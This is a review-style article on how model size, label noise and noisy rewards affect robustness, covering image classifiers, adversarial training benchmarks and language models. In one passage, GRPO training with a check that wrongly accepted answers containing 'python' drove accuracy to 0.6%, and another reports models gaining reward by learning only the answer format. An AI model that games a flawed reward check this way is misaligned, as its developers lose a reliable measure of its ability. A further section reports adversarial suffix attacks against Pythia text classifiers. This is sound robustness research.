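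Under the law, a smooth fit requires many parameters, but having them does not guarantee one. A model with 154 million parameters can also represent very steep functions, and training may produce one of them. Bubeck and Sellke show that a smooth fit exists with n(d + 1) parameters, by placing a bump of the right height at each training point. But that function returns zero wherever no training point is nearby, which in high dimensions is almost everywhere, so it is useless despite being smooth. The Lipschitz constant also measures the function's steepest slope anywhere, and that slope may occur far from any test input.

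The law applies only to models that fit part of the noise. Bubeck and Sellke point out that a small model can be smooth if training stops when the error reaches the noise level.

They also compare the law with real data, which they call highly speculative. If MNIST images vary in only 15 to 150 dimensions, nd is between about one and ten million. In an earlier experiment, robust accuracy on MNIST jumped from 10% to 90% at about 200,000 parameters and was still rising at three million. The rough agreement is encouraging, but the prediction depends largely on the chosen dimension, and the experiment measured robust accuracy, not smoothness.

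### Beyond isoperimetry

In *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, Wu, Huang and Zhang (2023) drop the condition on the inputs and require only that they be bounded. This weakens the bound to order √(n/p), which is about 0.2 for CIFAR-10 and 1.5 million parameters, too low to be a real constraint. A smooth fit might therefore need about as many parameters as examples, or d times as many, depending on how the inputs are distributed.

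Wu and colleagues also prove that, however many parameters a model has, fitting noise at n training points in d dimensions requires a Lipschitz constant of at least order n^(1/d). The gaps between training points shrink as n grows, so a function that follows the noise has to get steeper. With constants ignored, the bound is about 100 for 10,000 examples in two dimensions, but only 1.004 for 50,000 examples in 3,072 dimensions. At that size, only the number of parameters could limit how smooth the function can be.

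A small Lipschitz constant does not guarantee accurate predictions under attack. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) compares a model's squared error under attack on training and test data. If the model has ordinary training error E and Lipschitz constant L, and the attack moves each input by at most r, its training error under attack is at most (√E + Lr)². Its test error under attack is at least the noise variance σ². For an exact fit with σ² = 0.25 and Lr = 0.1, the training error under attack is therefore at most 0.01, while the test error under attack is at least 0.25. A smooth model that fits its training data exactly can thus look almost perfectly robust on that data and do much worse on new data. Much of this gap would exist without an attack, because the ordinary test error of an exact fit is also at least σ².

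More and colleagues use this gap to recover the bound of order n^(1/d) for all functions with a given Lipschitz constant. If they consider only functions with a small error under attack, the bound also depends on the size of the perturbation. Neither bound depends directly on the number of parameters.

### When spare parameters help

Hao and Zhang present their result as disproving the conjecture, suggested by Bubeck and Sellke's law, that overparameterisation with benign overfitting should improve robustness. The two theorems do not conflict. A linear model has one parameter per input dimension, so p = d and the law's bound on steepness becomes √n. Such a model can have far more parameters than examples and still have too few to fit the data smoothly, and the bound rises with the number of examples, as Hao and Zhang found.

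Extra parameters can also hurt a model that does not interpolate. Peng and Yang describe a result by Hassani and Javanmard (2024), who calculated the risk of adversarially trained two-layer networks on normally distributed data. Without an attack, overparameterised networks have the lowest risk, but as the attack gets stronger, smaller networks have lower adversarial risk. The adversarially trained networks do not interpolate, so fitting the noise exactly cannot be the cause. The result depends on the assumed distribution and training method, but it shows that a larger network can be less robust even when training already penalises sensitivity to attacks.

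How much a model that fits the noise can benefit from extra parameters depends on how close together the training points are. If they are far apart compared with the size of the perturbation, a model with enough parameters can fit each wrong target and return smoothly to the right answer before reaching the typical test input from which an attacker starts. If the perturbation can move a typical test input to many of the training points, every model that fits those points exactly is fragile, whatever its size.

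Few photographs are near-copies of one another when measured in pixels, so they belong to the first case. The fragility that label noise causes in image networks is therefore avoidable in principle, perhaps by using larger networks. But the widest networks that Gamba and colleagues tested spread wrong labels to the surrounding region. Sanyal and colleagues varied the noise rate but not the size of the network, so their experiments do not show whether a wider network trained on the same wrong labels would be easier or harder to attack.

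## Model size and errors on perturbed inputs, 2019 to 2026

Most comparisons between networks of different sizes on perturbed inputs use ordinary training sets, with no added label noise. Larger networks usually make fewer errors on perturbed inputs. They are also usually more accurate on unperturbed inputs, and many had more training data or a better training method, so size may explain only part of the difference.

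### Blur, masks and snow

ImageNet-C, which Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich released in 2019, made such comparisons routine. It applies 15 kinds of synthetic corruption, such as blur, sensor noise and fog, to ImageNet's test photographs at five strengths. Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025) point out in *CNS-Bench* that the results showed one classifier can be less accurate than another overall and still lose accuracy more gradually as the corruption gets worse.

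*CrowdCC* (2026) is a benchmark for networks that count people in photographs. The network whose error rose least when images were corrupted, by a median of 12.2%, did not have the lowest error on corrupted images in any of the four datasets. The best network on clean images was also the best on corrupted images in only one dataset.

Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, compared 36 image classifiers on random perturbations, geometric masks, ImageNet-C corruptions and changes of artistic style. They call these disturbances attacks, but they did not search for each model's weak points, so most of them are input noise. Their failure rate is the share of images that a model classifies correctly before the disturbance and wrongly after it. This excludes images that the model already got wrong before the disturbance, which removes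 part of a more accurate model's advantage.

A tenfold increase in parameters was associated with a failure rate 13.4 percentage points lower, and a tenfold increase in training images with one 3.2 points lower. The fitted line for training images falls from 36% at 1.2 million images to 23% at 22 billion, about the same drop as for one tenfold increase in parameters. Each factor was fitted separately, however, and larger models tended to have more training data (correlation 0.59), so some of the apparent effect of size may be due to data. Within the DINOv2 family, whose models share a training set, larger models still failed less often, and the largest had the lowest failure rate of all 36 models, at 10.3%.

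Dünkel and colleagues tested more than 40 classifiers on images that a generative model had gradually altered, for instance by adding more and more snow. Larger models lost less accuracy, which the researchers attribute to their higher standard accuracy rather than to the number of parameters itself. Models pretrained on unlabelled images were also more robust than models pretrained on a larger labelled set.

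Even within one model family, the effect of model size on robustness to input noise can reverse with the task. *REOBench* (2025) applied corruptions to satellite and aerial images and compared two sizes of vision transformer within each of two model families. The larger model lost less performance than the smaller one when classifying whole scenes, but more when labeling individual regions or locating objects.

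### Small networks on noisy digits

Kumar (2025), in *Understanding Generalization, Robustness, and Interpretability in Low-Capacity Neural Networks*, trained networks of different sizes, each with one hidden layer, to tell handwritten fours from nines. He used the same data, learning rate and number of training passes for each. He perturbed the test images and measured F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls with both missed digits and false alarms.

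When Kumar blacked out a random patch of 7 by 7 pixels, F1 was 0.847 with 24 hidden units, 0.860 with 48 and 0.862 with 64. The network with 64 units also beat the one with 24 at every level of Gaussian noise tested. He suggests that the larger networks learned a more redundant representation, so losing some pixels mattered less.

This result counts against the idea that a more flexible network must be more sensitive to disturbed inputs. But the differences are small, and scores on clean digits also improved slightly up to 64 units, so the larger network may have been a better classifier overall. Nearly all the labels were correct, so there was little label noise to make a flexible function steep. Even the smallest of the three networks has about 19,000 parameters, more than the roughly 12,000 fours and nines in MNIST's training set, so the experiment compares only networks that are already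 large for their data.

### Accuracy on the line

In 2021 John Miller and colleagues plotted many models' accuracy on test data like their training data (standard accuracy) against their accuracy on data from a different source (shifted data). Across many architectures, datasets and training settings, the points lay close to a rising straight line, a pattern now called accuracy on the line. Where the pattern holds exactly, two models with the same standard accuracy also have the same accuracy on shifted data, whatever their sizes. Extra flexibility then affects accuracy on shifted data only through its effect on standard accuracy.

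Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, show that label noise can reverse the slope. They argue that a classifier that fits every wrong label has to distinguish each mislabelled example from similar, correctly labelled ones, and that it can do so using nuisance features, which are parts of the input unrelated to the true label. The weights on these features do little harm on ordinary test data, but can do more if a shift in the data moves many nuisance features at once.

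Suppose a linear classifier gives a test input a score of 1, where any positive score means the right class, and puts a weight of 0.01 on each of 1,000 nuisance features. If each of those features shifts by 0.3 in the direction that lowers the score, the score falls by 3 and the answer becomes wrong. With only 100 such features, the score would fall by 0.3 and the answer would stay right. Independent random shifts of the same typical size would mostly cancel, changing the score by about 0.1 even with 1,000 features.

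Sanyal and colleagues prove that the probability of an error approaches 1 exponentially fast as the classifier uses more nuisance features, provided that the weights on these features are neither too small nor too unequal and the average shift works against them. The theorem applies to one class at a time, because a shift that lowers the scores of one class increases the classifier's confidence about the other.

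In linear simulations, a larger training set always raised standard accuracy, but when labels were noisy it lowered accuracy on shifted data, because more data at the same noise rate brings more wrong labels to fit. In this setting, a natural change in the data can happen to point along the direction in which the model absorbed the noise, whereas in minimum-norm regression an attacker had to find that direction.

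They tested the reversal on two image datasets. The first was a version of MNIST in which the task was to decide whether a digit was below five, and each digit's colour partly predicted the label. They flipped some training labels and trained three-layer networks to zero training error. The shifted test set had correct labels and a weaker link between colour and label. When few training labels were wrong, networks that did better on the original distribution also did better on the shifted one, but when many were wrong, those networks did worse on the shifted one.

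The second dataset contained satellite images with 30 possible labels, arranged so that the region of the world shown in an image partly predicted its label. Sanyal and colleagues set the label noise rate to 50% and trained more than 400 models, varying architecture, width, learning rate and weight decay.

| Training labels | Fit to the training data | Relation between accuracy on original and shifted data |
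|---|---|---|
| Without added noise | Exact | Positive |
| 50% noise | Exact | Negative |
| 50% noise | Not exact | Positive, but weaker |

The models in the last row stopped training early, had stronger regularisation or were narrower, so limiting flexibility restored the usual relation. This supports part of the classical view, that when labels are very noisy, a learner flexible enough to fit them all can gain standard accuracy but lose accuracy on shifted data. It does not show that wider networks do worse in general, because the correlation is across models that differ in several settings at once. The 50% noise rate is also far higher than in most datasets, and the reversal on these images required the misleading colour or region as well as the wrong labels.

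### Larger networks under attack

RobustBench is a public ranking of defended image classifiers. It scores each classifier under AutoAttack and lowers the score if someone finds a stronger attack. Most entries differ in method and data as well as size. However, two papers from 2021, *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* and *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, each compare networks of several sizes trained on the same number of synthetic images. The table shows their CIFAR-10 results at a perturbation limit of 8/255.

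| Network | Parameters | Standard, 1 million images | Robust, 1 million images | Standard, 100 million images | Robust, 100 million images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 11 million | 83.5% | 56.7% | 87.4% | 58.5% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 36 million | 87.3% | 60.7% | 87.5% | 63.4% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 267 million | 88.5% | 64.2% | 88.7% | 66.1% |

With the amount of data and the method fixed, each larger network had higher standard and robust accuracy, but the gains shrank. With a million synthetic images, a still deeper network, WideResNet-106-16, raised robust accuracy by only another 0.4 points and left standard accuracy unchanged. These results favour more flexible models, but only when training penalises sensitivity to attacks.

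Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, varied size and data together to find a formula for their effects. They adversarially trained eight Wide ResNets, with between 6 and 316 million parameters, using the TRADES loss. Generative models supplied between 5 and 100 million synthetic CIFAR-10 images, and with rare exceptions each network saw each image only once. They then fitted the loss on test images as

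L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other symbols are constants that depend partly on the quality of the images. Adding parameters shrinks the first term and adding images shrinks the second. E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited amount of both.

In this formula, a larger network always has a lower loss at a fixed amount of data. The formula accurately predicted the loss on two sets of images left out of the fit, so any rise in loss with size must have been small over the range of sizes tested. The networks saw each image only once, which gave them little opportunity to memorise it, so the result is little evidence of how large networks behave when they train repeatedly on the same noisy data.

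The conclusion changes if compute is fixed instead of data. Training compute is proportional to the number of parameters times the number of images, so a larger network must train on fewer images. For ideal images, the fit implies that the best use of 100 times the compute is to increase both nearly equally, with about 9 times the parameters and 11 times the images. For the poorest images tested, the best split is about 29 times the parameters and 3.5 times the images, because adding more poor images helps little.

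By this rule, the previous record holder, with 267 million parameters, was too large for the compute used to train it. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same compute to train a 79-million-parameter network on more data, and robust accuracy rose from 70.7% to 71.6%. They then trained a network larger than any used in the fit, on real images and 300 million synthetic ones, and reached 73.7% robust accuracy and 93.7% standard accuracy.

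### Perturbed images that change class

The scaling law predicts that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 will level off near 90%, even with unlimited compute and perfect synthetic images. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, nearly a billion times as many as the record network used.

Bartoldson and colleagues examined the 2,629 of 10,000 test images that their best network misclassified under attack, to find out why accuracy should plateau below 100%. Three team members and the language model GPT-4 classified the perturbed images. The people were on average 25 percentage points less accurate than on the original versions. If they had classified all the other perturbed images correctly, their overall accuracy would have been 90.5%, very close to the predicted plateau.

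Their proposed explanation is that the attack sometimes changes what an image shows. They counted a perturbed image as valid if at least two of the four classifiers chose the original label or one person chose it with high confidence. By this test, 727 images were invalid. In 39% of these, most of the people made the same mistake as the network because, for example, a perturbed horse now looked like another animal. The rest no longer clearly showed anything.

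Removing the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5%, and the estimate for people from 90.5% to 96.5%. Some of the errors that the benchmark counts as fragility therefore come from its own invalid images, and neither a larger model nor different training could correct them. However, the removal covers only images that the network got wrong, so it could only raise the network's score.

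The close match between the plateau and human accuracy is suggestive, but both numbers are uncertain. The plateau is an extrapolation far beyond any network trained so far, and the human figure comes from three researchers looking at images made to fool a network rather than people.

The invalid images also weaken one argument that CIFAR-10 allows perfect robustness. Yang and colleagues had found that no permitted perturbation can turn a test image into a training image of another class. But a perturbed image can resemble another class without matching any photograph in the dataset.

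### The best networks now

The network that Bartoldson and colleagues trained in 2024 still led RobustBench's CIFAR-10 ranking in April 2026, with 73.71% robust accuracy. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) also lists it first. A modified version, MeanSparse, had reached 75.28% under AutoAttack, but an attack adapted to the modification reduced this to 73.10%.

The highest standard accuracy in the same ranking is 95.23%, from a system that combines two networks and has 68.06% robust accuracy. On CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many classes, the top-ranked network on RobustBench has 75.22% standard accuracy but only 42.66% robust accuracy.

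Larger models have not eliminated the loss of standard accuracy that comes with adversarial training. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared RobustBench networks with ordinarily trained ones. For 41 of the CIFAR-10 networks, there was a published result for exactly the same architecture under ordinary training. The adversarially trained versions had lower standard accuracy, by 7.9 percentage points on average and by at least 2.2 points in every case. Because the architectures match, a difference in size cannot explain the loss. Many of the adversarially trained networks also had extra training images, so the loss with equal data may be larger.

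### When data and shape matter more than size

A network can be large enough to represent a robust classifier and still not learn one. Prach and Lampert prove this in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024), using a task much like Nakkiran's second example. A string of random bits determines the label, and one fragile extra feature also reveals it. Nakkiran used a rule linking the bits to the label that is hard to compute, while Prach and Lampert use an arbitrary one, which a robust learner can find only from the data.

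With 1,024 training examples, the construction uses 16 bits, which have 65,536 combinations. The training data cover at most 1.6% of these, and because the rule is arbitrary, they give no information about the rest. Any learner, however flexible, therefore has a robust accuracy below 51% when averaged over all possible rules. A robust classifier exists and, at least at this size, is easy to store once known, but the training data are not enough to determine it.

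Prach and Lampert found signs of the same problem in real images. Their networks, built to have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, could fit CIFAR-10's training images robustly but did much worse on new images. The adversarially trained network that Yang and colleagues tested showed the same gap. More training data reliably raised robust accuracy on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Ordinary networks could also classify images well from directions that contain only a tiny share of the pixel variation. A robust classifier can't use these directions because a small perturbation overwhelms them.

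Prach and Lampert conclude that the amount of data is the main limit on robust accuracy. The RobustBench comparison is weak evidence against this conclusion. Using 100 times as many synthetic images helped a ResNet-18 less than replacing it with the largest network, but the two columns come from different training methods, and synthetic images may add less than the same number of new photographs.

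Where a network has its parameters can matter as much as how many it has. Image networks process a picture in several stages, and the last stage usually contains most of the weights. *GRAPE* (Ye, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments by Huang and colleagues in which reducing the capacity of the last stage sometimes made adversarially trained networks more robust. So even with adversarial training, the gains from size in the RobustBench comparison do not extend to every way of adding parameters.

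Ye and colleagues started adversarial training with a small network and added hidden channels as training went on. On CIFAR-10, a network that grew into a standard ResNet-18 reached 56.5% robust accuracy, compared with 51.7% for one that had this shape from the start. A version that added channels where they seemed most useful reached 56.9% with about a fifth fewer parameters. Only the networks that grew used a method for stabilising weights during training, so growth may account for only part of the gain. The attack was also weaker than AutoAttack, so these scores are not comparable with RobustBench's. The range of functions a network can represent cannot explain the gap of almost five percentage points between the first two networks, because both had the same final size and shape.

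### Language models of different sizes

Language models allow a cleaner test of size, because some developers train models of different sizes on the same text. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) used the Pythia family, all trained on the same 300 billion tokens (words and parts of words). They turned models with 7.6 million to about 12 billion parameters into text classifiers, using the same number of examples for each model. Their attacks added a short string of tokens to the text, and they measured how often this changed a correct answer to a wrong one.

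Without adversarial training, size had no consistent effect. When models judged whether a film review was positive, the strongest attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. In spam detection, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 124 million. When models compared the lengths of two words, size made no difference. Results for a second model family, Qwen2.5, were also mixed, with smaller differences between sizes.

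All the spam classifiers were at least 98% accurate before the attack, so differences in standard accuracy cannot explain the spam result. Greater flexibility therefore helped on some tasks and not on others when pretraining data and method were held fixed.

Adversarial training made models of every size much harder to attack, and on tasks such as spam detection it brought the attack success rate below 5%. Larger models needed fewer training examples to reach a given level of robustness, but more compute overall, because they use more compute per example. They were also more robust than smaller models when the attacker inserted the string a little before the end of the text, instead of at the end as in training. No model reliably resisted attacks that put the string at the beginning.

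Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, used data released by Howe and colleagues to estimate how the compute needed to defend a model grows with its size. He registered his method and decision rule before looking at the results. For eight Pythia spam classifiers, with 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters, he calculated the compute that adversarial training needed to reduce the attack's success rate to 10% or less. This compute grew in proportion to model size to the power 0.60, with a 95% interval from 0.42 to 0.78.

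At that rate, a model ten times as large needs about four times as much compute for its defence. Pretraining compute grows tenfold for the same increase in size, so defence falls from about 0.3% of pretraining compute for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest. The number of training examples needed also falls, to a little over a third of its previous value with each tenfold increase in size. The exponents for three other tasks were between 0.35 and 0.49.

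To keep compute similar across model sizes, Howe and colleagues gave the smallest of their eight models 60 rounds of adversarial training and the largest only five, with attacks that strengthened faster. Canale notes that this probably made defending the small models appear to take more compute than necessary, which would bias the exponent downward. The four smallest models had the same number of rounds, but their exponent of 0.25 has an interval from −0.37 to 0.87, which is too wide to be conclusive.

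The exponent also depends on the attack used in training. No model of any size reached the 10% target against the stronger attack when trained only against random strings.

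## Language models trained on noisy text and noisy rewards

Noise can enter a language model's training at two points. In pretraining, the model learns to predict each token of a text from the tokens before it. The text supplies both the inputs and the targets, so a garbled web page corrupts both. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model writes answers to problems, a program checks them, and training makes the answers that pass more likely. The rewards are noisy if the reference answers are wrong, or if the program rejects correct answers or accepts wrong ones.

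### Random tokens and diverging runs

Developers often suspect noisy text when an expensive pretraining run fails. Zhang, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence*, tested this by adding random tokens to clean text. They trained models with 472 million to 5.2 billion parameters and repeated each setting with 20 random seeds. They counted a run as diverged if its loss stayed more than 0.5 above its previous minimum for at least 600 consecutive steps. A rise of 0.5 means the model assigns about 40% less probability to the correct next token. No run diverged on clean text.

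When the same share of tokens was noise, larger models diverged more often, and depth mattered far more than width. Widening a ten-layer model from 542 million to 3.4 billion parameters had a limited effect. Deepening a model from 5 to 35 layers at a fixed width made divergence much more common, even though it added fewer parameters (from 1.1 to 2.5 billion). When 5% of the tokens were noise, the 35-layer model diverged in three of 20 runs.

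Parameter count is therefore a poor guide to whether noise will make training diverge. Zhang and colleagues also tested mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. These diverged about as often as ordinary models with the same number of parameters in use, despite having far more in total. Part of the effect of depth may come from the set-up. The researchers adjusted the learning rate across sizes with a method designed mainly for changes in width, so the deeper models may have been closer to instability before any noise was added.

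Divergence is a different failure from fitting noise. A network that has fitted wrong labels has a low training loss, but in a diverged run the training loss rises, so the model fits neither the noise nor the text. These models also had little opportunity to memorise anything, because training covered less than one pass through the data.

In a 540-million-parameter model with 55% noise, random tokens drawn from a list of five caused more divergence than tokens drawn from the whole vocabulary of 200,000, even though they were easier to predict. The lowest possible average loss on a token known to be noise is ln 5, or 1.6, for the short list and ln 200,000, or 12.2, for the full vocabulary. The choice of the five tokens made little difference. Ru and colleagues had reported in 2025 that noise caused no divergence, but they had used only the full vocabulary.

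Zhang and colleagues traced the problem to attention, the mechanism that sets how much weight a model gives each earlier token. Attention computes a score for each pair of tokens by multiplying two vectors, a query and a key. In the noisy runs these vectors grew longer, which raised the largest scores. When one score is much larger than the rest, nearly all the weight falls on a single token and training becomes unstable. QK-layernorm, which rescales queries and keys to a standard size, prevented every divergence in the 540-million-parameter model. Without it, all 20 runs had diverged at 70% noise. Rescaling hardly changes the number of parameters, so a model's size alone does not make it diverge on noisy text.

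In the runs that stayed stable, more noise still led to a higher loss on clean text. This is closer to the damage wrong labels do to an image classifier. However, the researchers report the result only for the 540-million-parameter model, so it does not show whether noise harms larger models more.

### What noisy data are worth

Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman (2025), in *Scaling Laws Revisited*, add data quality to the usual formula for a language model's loss:

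L = A/N^α + B/(D^β·Q^γ) + E.

N and D again stand for parameters and training data, now counted in tokens, and Q is a quality score that equals 1 for clean data. The idea behind the formula is effective sample size, the number of clean examples that would be as useful as the noisy ones. For a task with two classes in which noise flips each label at random with probability η, it is

D_eff = D(1 − 2η)².

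Random flips at rate η shrink the difference between the classes by a factor of 1 − 2η, as in a nearest-neighbour vote. A learner can correct for this by dividing by 1 − 2η, but that multiplies the variance by 1/(1 − 2η)², and it takes that many times as many examples to average the extra variance away. The learner therefore needs about 2.8 times as many examples at 20% noise and 25 times as many at 40%.

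Noisy text lost less of its value than this in the experiments. Subramanyam and colleagues trained a small eight-layer model on 100 million, 1 billion and 10 billion tokens of web text. They corrupted up to half of the documents by replacing half of the tokens in each with random ones, and defined Q as the share of documents left intact. In the best fit, the exponents on D and Q (β and γ) were both 0.40. Because D^β·Q^γ equals (D·Q^(γ/β))^β, the effective sample size is D·Q^(γ/β), which here is almost exactly D·Q. A dataset with 20% of its documents corrupted was therefore worth about 80% of a clean one. The corrupted documents contributed almost nothing, but they did not make the intact ones less useful. In a translation task, where γ was 0.17 and β was 0.25, a dataset with the same share of corruption was worth about 86% of a clean one.

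Subramanyam and colleagues conclude from the low values of γ that the effective amount of data shrinks more slowly than quality does. That conclusion does not follow for web text, because the rate depends on γ divided by β.

In the formula, N and Q appear in separate terms, so a given amount of noise adds the same loss to a small model as to a large one. This is an untested assumption, because the researchers trained only one size of model for each task.

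### Rewards from an imperfect check

Most studies of noisy rewards use an algorithm called GRPO. It samples a group of answers to each problem, such as 16, and gives each answer a reward of 1 if it passes the check and 0 if it fails. It then calculates each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If four of the 16 answers pass, each passing answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each failing answer gets −0.58. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely.

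Suppose the check rejects a correct answer with probability FN and accepts a wrong one with probability FP. Correct answers then earn 1 − FN on average and wrong ones earn FP, a difference of

J = 1 − FN − FP.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive what happens next in a simplified model of GRPO. If p is the probability of a wrong answer, σ(p) is the standard deviation of the rewards and c is the learning rate, then

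dp/dt = −c·J·p²(1 − p)²/σ(p).

In this model, training eliminates wrong answers when J is positive and correct answers when J is negative. Noise that leaves J positive therefore slows learning but doesn't change the final result. With both error rates at 20%, J is 0.6, the same factor of 1 − 2η by which label noise shrinks the difference between classes.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B, a model with three billion parameters, to write Python programs. Its accuracy rose when J was positive and fell when J was negative. But in practice, training stops after a limited time, so slower learning still lowers accuracy. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, lists the final scores from this experiment as 20.8 with a perfect check and about 15 at J = 0.3.

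The equation assumes that errors depend only on whether an answer is correct. A wrong reference answer breaks this assumption, because the check then always rejects the correct answer and accepts one particular wrong answer.

### A training set that was not fully wrong

In 2025 several groups reported that errors in rewards do little harm. Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on reference answers that were supposed to be entirely wrong. Its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, came within 5% of the accuracy it reached with correct answers. Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards on 40% of questions, and Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on the same test, compared with 75.9% without noise.

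Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, checked 20 of the supposedly wrong answers used by Shao and colleagues and found that eight were correct. Some problems had several valid answers, but the original key listed only one. In other cases, the checking program had not recognised the right answer in a different form. Zhu and Kang used GPT-5 Pro to list the valid answers to every problem and removed the 16.4% of "wrong" answers that matched, which left 12,769 problems with wrong answers.

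The same model scored 9.0 percentage points lower on MATH-500 after training on these problems than after training on correct answers, and 8.5 to 10 points lower on two other sets of competition problems. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting its final answer in a box. A model's improvement over its starting point is therefore weak evidence that it has learned from noisy answers, since it may have learned only the format.

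The wrong answers were easy to learn because they were the model's own earlier mistakes. During training, the model received 149% more reward on them than on correct answers. When given several attempts at each problem, it solved fewer problems after training than before.

Contamination probably explains only part of the earlier result. In Zhu and Kang's experiments, the accuracy loss grew from 1.5 points at 10% noise to 9.8 points at 100%. If the loss grew steadily in between, making 16% of the answers correct would recover about 1.5 points, but the gap between the two studies is about 4 points. The rest could come from other differences in training, or the first few correct answers may improve accuracy more than later ones.

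They also tried random whole numbers as reference answers, and accuracy fell below the starting model's. GRPO's scaling may contribute, because if only one answer in 16 happens to match the random number, it gets an advantage of 3.9, more than twice the advantage each correct answer gets when four of 16 are correct.

The best evidence about real errors comes from an experiment on translating questions into database queries. Researchers corrected 600 examples from a widely used training set and found mistakes in 372 of them (62%). Five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters were all 5.7 to 12.1 points less accurate after training on the original examples than after training on the corrected ones. Noisy rewards can therefore reduce the accuracy of even very large models.

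### Errors that cancel and errors that repeat

*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) reports a more favourable result with a different kind of noise. The researchers trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short programming problems, each with three tests. With a chosen probability, they reversed all the test results for a group of 16 answers together. Late in training, the average score was within 1 point of the noise-free score at noise rates up to 20%, and 2 points below it at 30%. The best scores during training were 8 points lower at 40% noise and 30 points lower at 50%. The estimates are rough because the evaluation used only 90 problems and a few runs per setting. At 20% noise, the 95% interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

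Reversing a whole group's rewards flips the sign of every advantage without changing its size, so at noise rate p the average advantage is 1 − 2p times the correct one. Plesner and colleagues redrew the errors each time a problem appeared. Each problem appeared about 33 times in 260 steps, so at 20% noise about 26 correct updates outweighed seven reversed ones.

A wrong answer in a fixed training set, like a wrong label on a photograph, is the same on every pass, so repeated passes don't average out the error.

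The way errors are grouped also matters. At a noise rate of 10%, reversing whole groups lowered Qwen3 8B's best score from 0.900 to 0.891. Reversing the results of individual answers lowered it to 0.864, and reversing single test results to 0.854. These errors change which answers in a group look best, so GRPO compares the answers wrongly.

Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, distinguish wrong reference answers that the model sometimes gives from those it never gives. If the model never gives the wrong answer, all of its attempts earn 0, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. If it does give the wrong answer, training reinforces the mistake. They trained Qwen3-4B on 800 mathematics problems with each kind of error. Its average accuracy on six mathematics tests was 24.8% before training.

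| Share of wrong reference answers | Accuracy if the model never gives them | Accuracy if the model gives them |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5% | 38.2% |
| 50% | 36.1% | 35.5% |
| 90% | 36.2% | 21.7% |

Although 90% of the problems taught the model nothing, the other 80 raised its accuracy by 11 points. A model can therefore appear to tolerate a very high noise rate because it needs few correct examples. When the wrong answers were ones the model itself gave, training at the same noise rate made it less accurate.

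Reward errors are even more harmful when a model can learn to trigger them. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which the check wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python". Accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct check.

### Models that fit wrong answers quickly

Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, compared two model families, Qwen and Llama, on the same kinds of task. They replaced a share of the reference answers with each model's own most common wrong answer. With up to 30% of the answers wrong, most models did about as well as with correct answers. Qwen models kept improving on mathematics and science with up to 70% wrong. Llama models did clearly worse once 50% were wrong, and so did Qwen models on graph puzzles, which are rare in pretraining data.

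On mathematics, Llama's reward during training rose almost equally fast at every noise rate, so it fitted wrong answers nearly as easily as right ones. It also learned correct answers quickly. With only eight training problems, all correctly labelled, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model reached its maximum reward after 55 steps, while a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model took 302. Over those steps, the Qwen model gained 30 points on MATH-500 and the Llama model gained 11. By a language model's assessment, Llama's reasoning often did not support its correct answers, which suggests that it had memorised them.

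This partly fits the classical view, because noise did the most harm to the models that fitted it most readily. But Rahman and colleagues changed how Llama responded to noise without changing its size. They trained the three-billion-parameter base model on another 52 billion tokens of mathematical text, then on about 43,500 worked solutions with explicit reasoning. With 70% of the reference answers wrong, this model improved on test problems, while the standard instruction-tuned version did not. The two have the same architecture, so the difference comes from their earlier training.

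### How far the type of noise explains the disagreement

| Study | Source of the errors | Noise rate | Models | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and Kang | The model's own wrong answers, re-checked | 10–100% | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 1.5 points lost at 10%, 9.8 at 100% |
| Zhu and Kang | Human mistakes in database queries | 62% | Five models, 32–685 billion parameters | 5.7–12.1 points lost |
| Rahman and colleagues | The model's most common wrong answer | Up to 90% | Qwen and Llama, 1.5–8 billion | Mostly little loss up to 30%, then large differences between models |
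| Plesner and colleagues | Reversed test results, redrawn each time | 5–50% | Mainly Qwen3 8B | About 2 points lost at 30%, sharp fall from 40% |
| Yang and colleagues | Wrong answers the model gives or never gives | 10–90% | Mainly Qwen3-4B | Below starting accuracy at 90% if the model gives them |

At low noise rates, the studies' results differ less than their titles suggest. A loss of 1.5 points at 10% noise is within the uncertainty of the programming experiment, and researchers can reasonably call it either tolerable or harmful. At higher rates, much of the difference comes from whether errors repeat. Zhu and Kang argue that the random reversals used by Lv and colleagues do not resemble real checks, which usually make the same mistake on the same answer.

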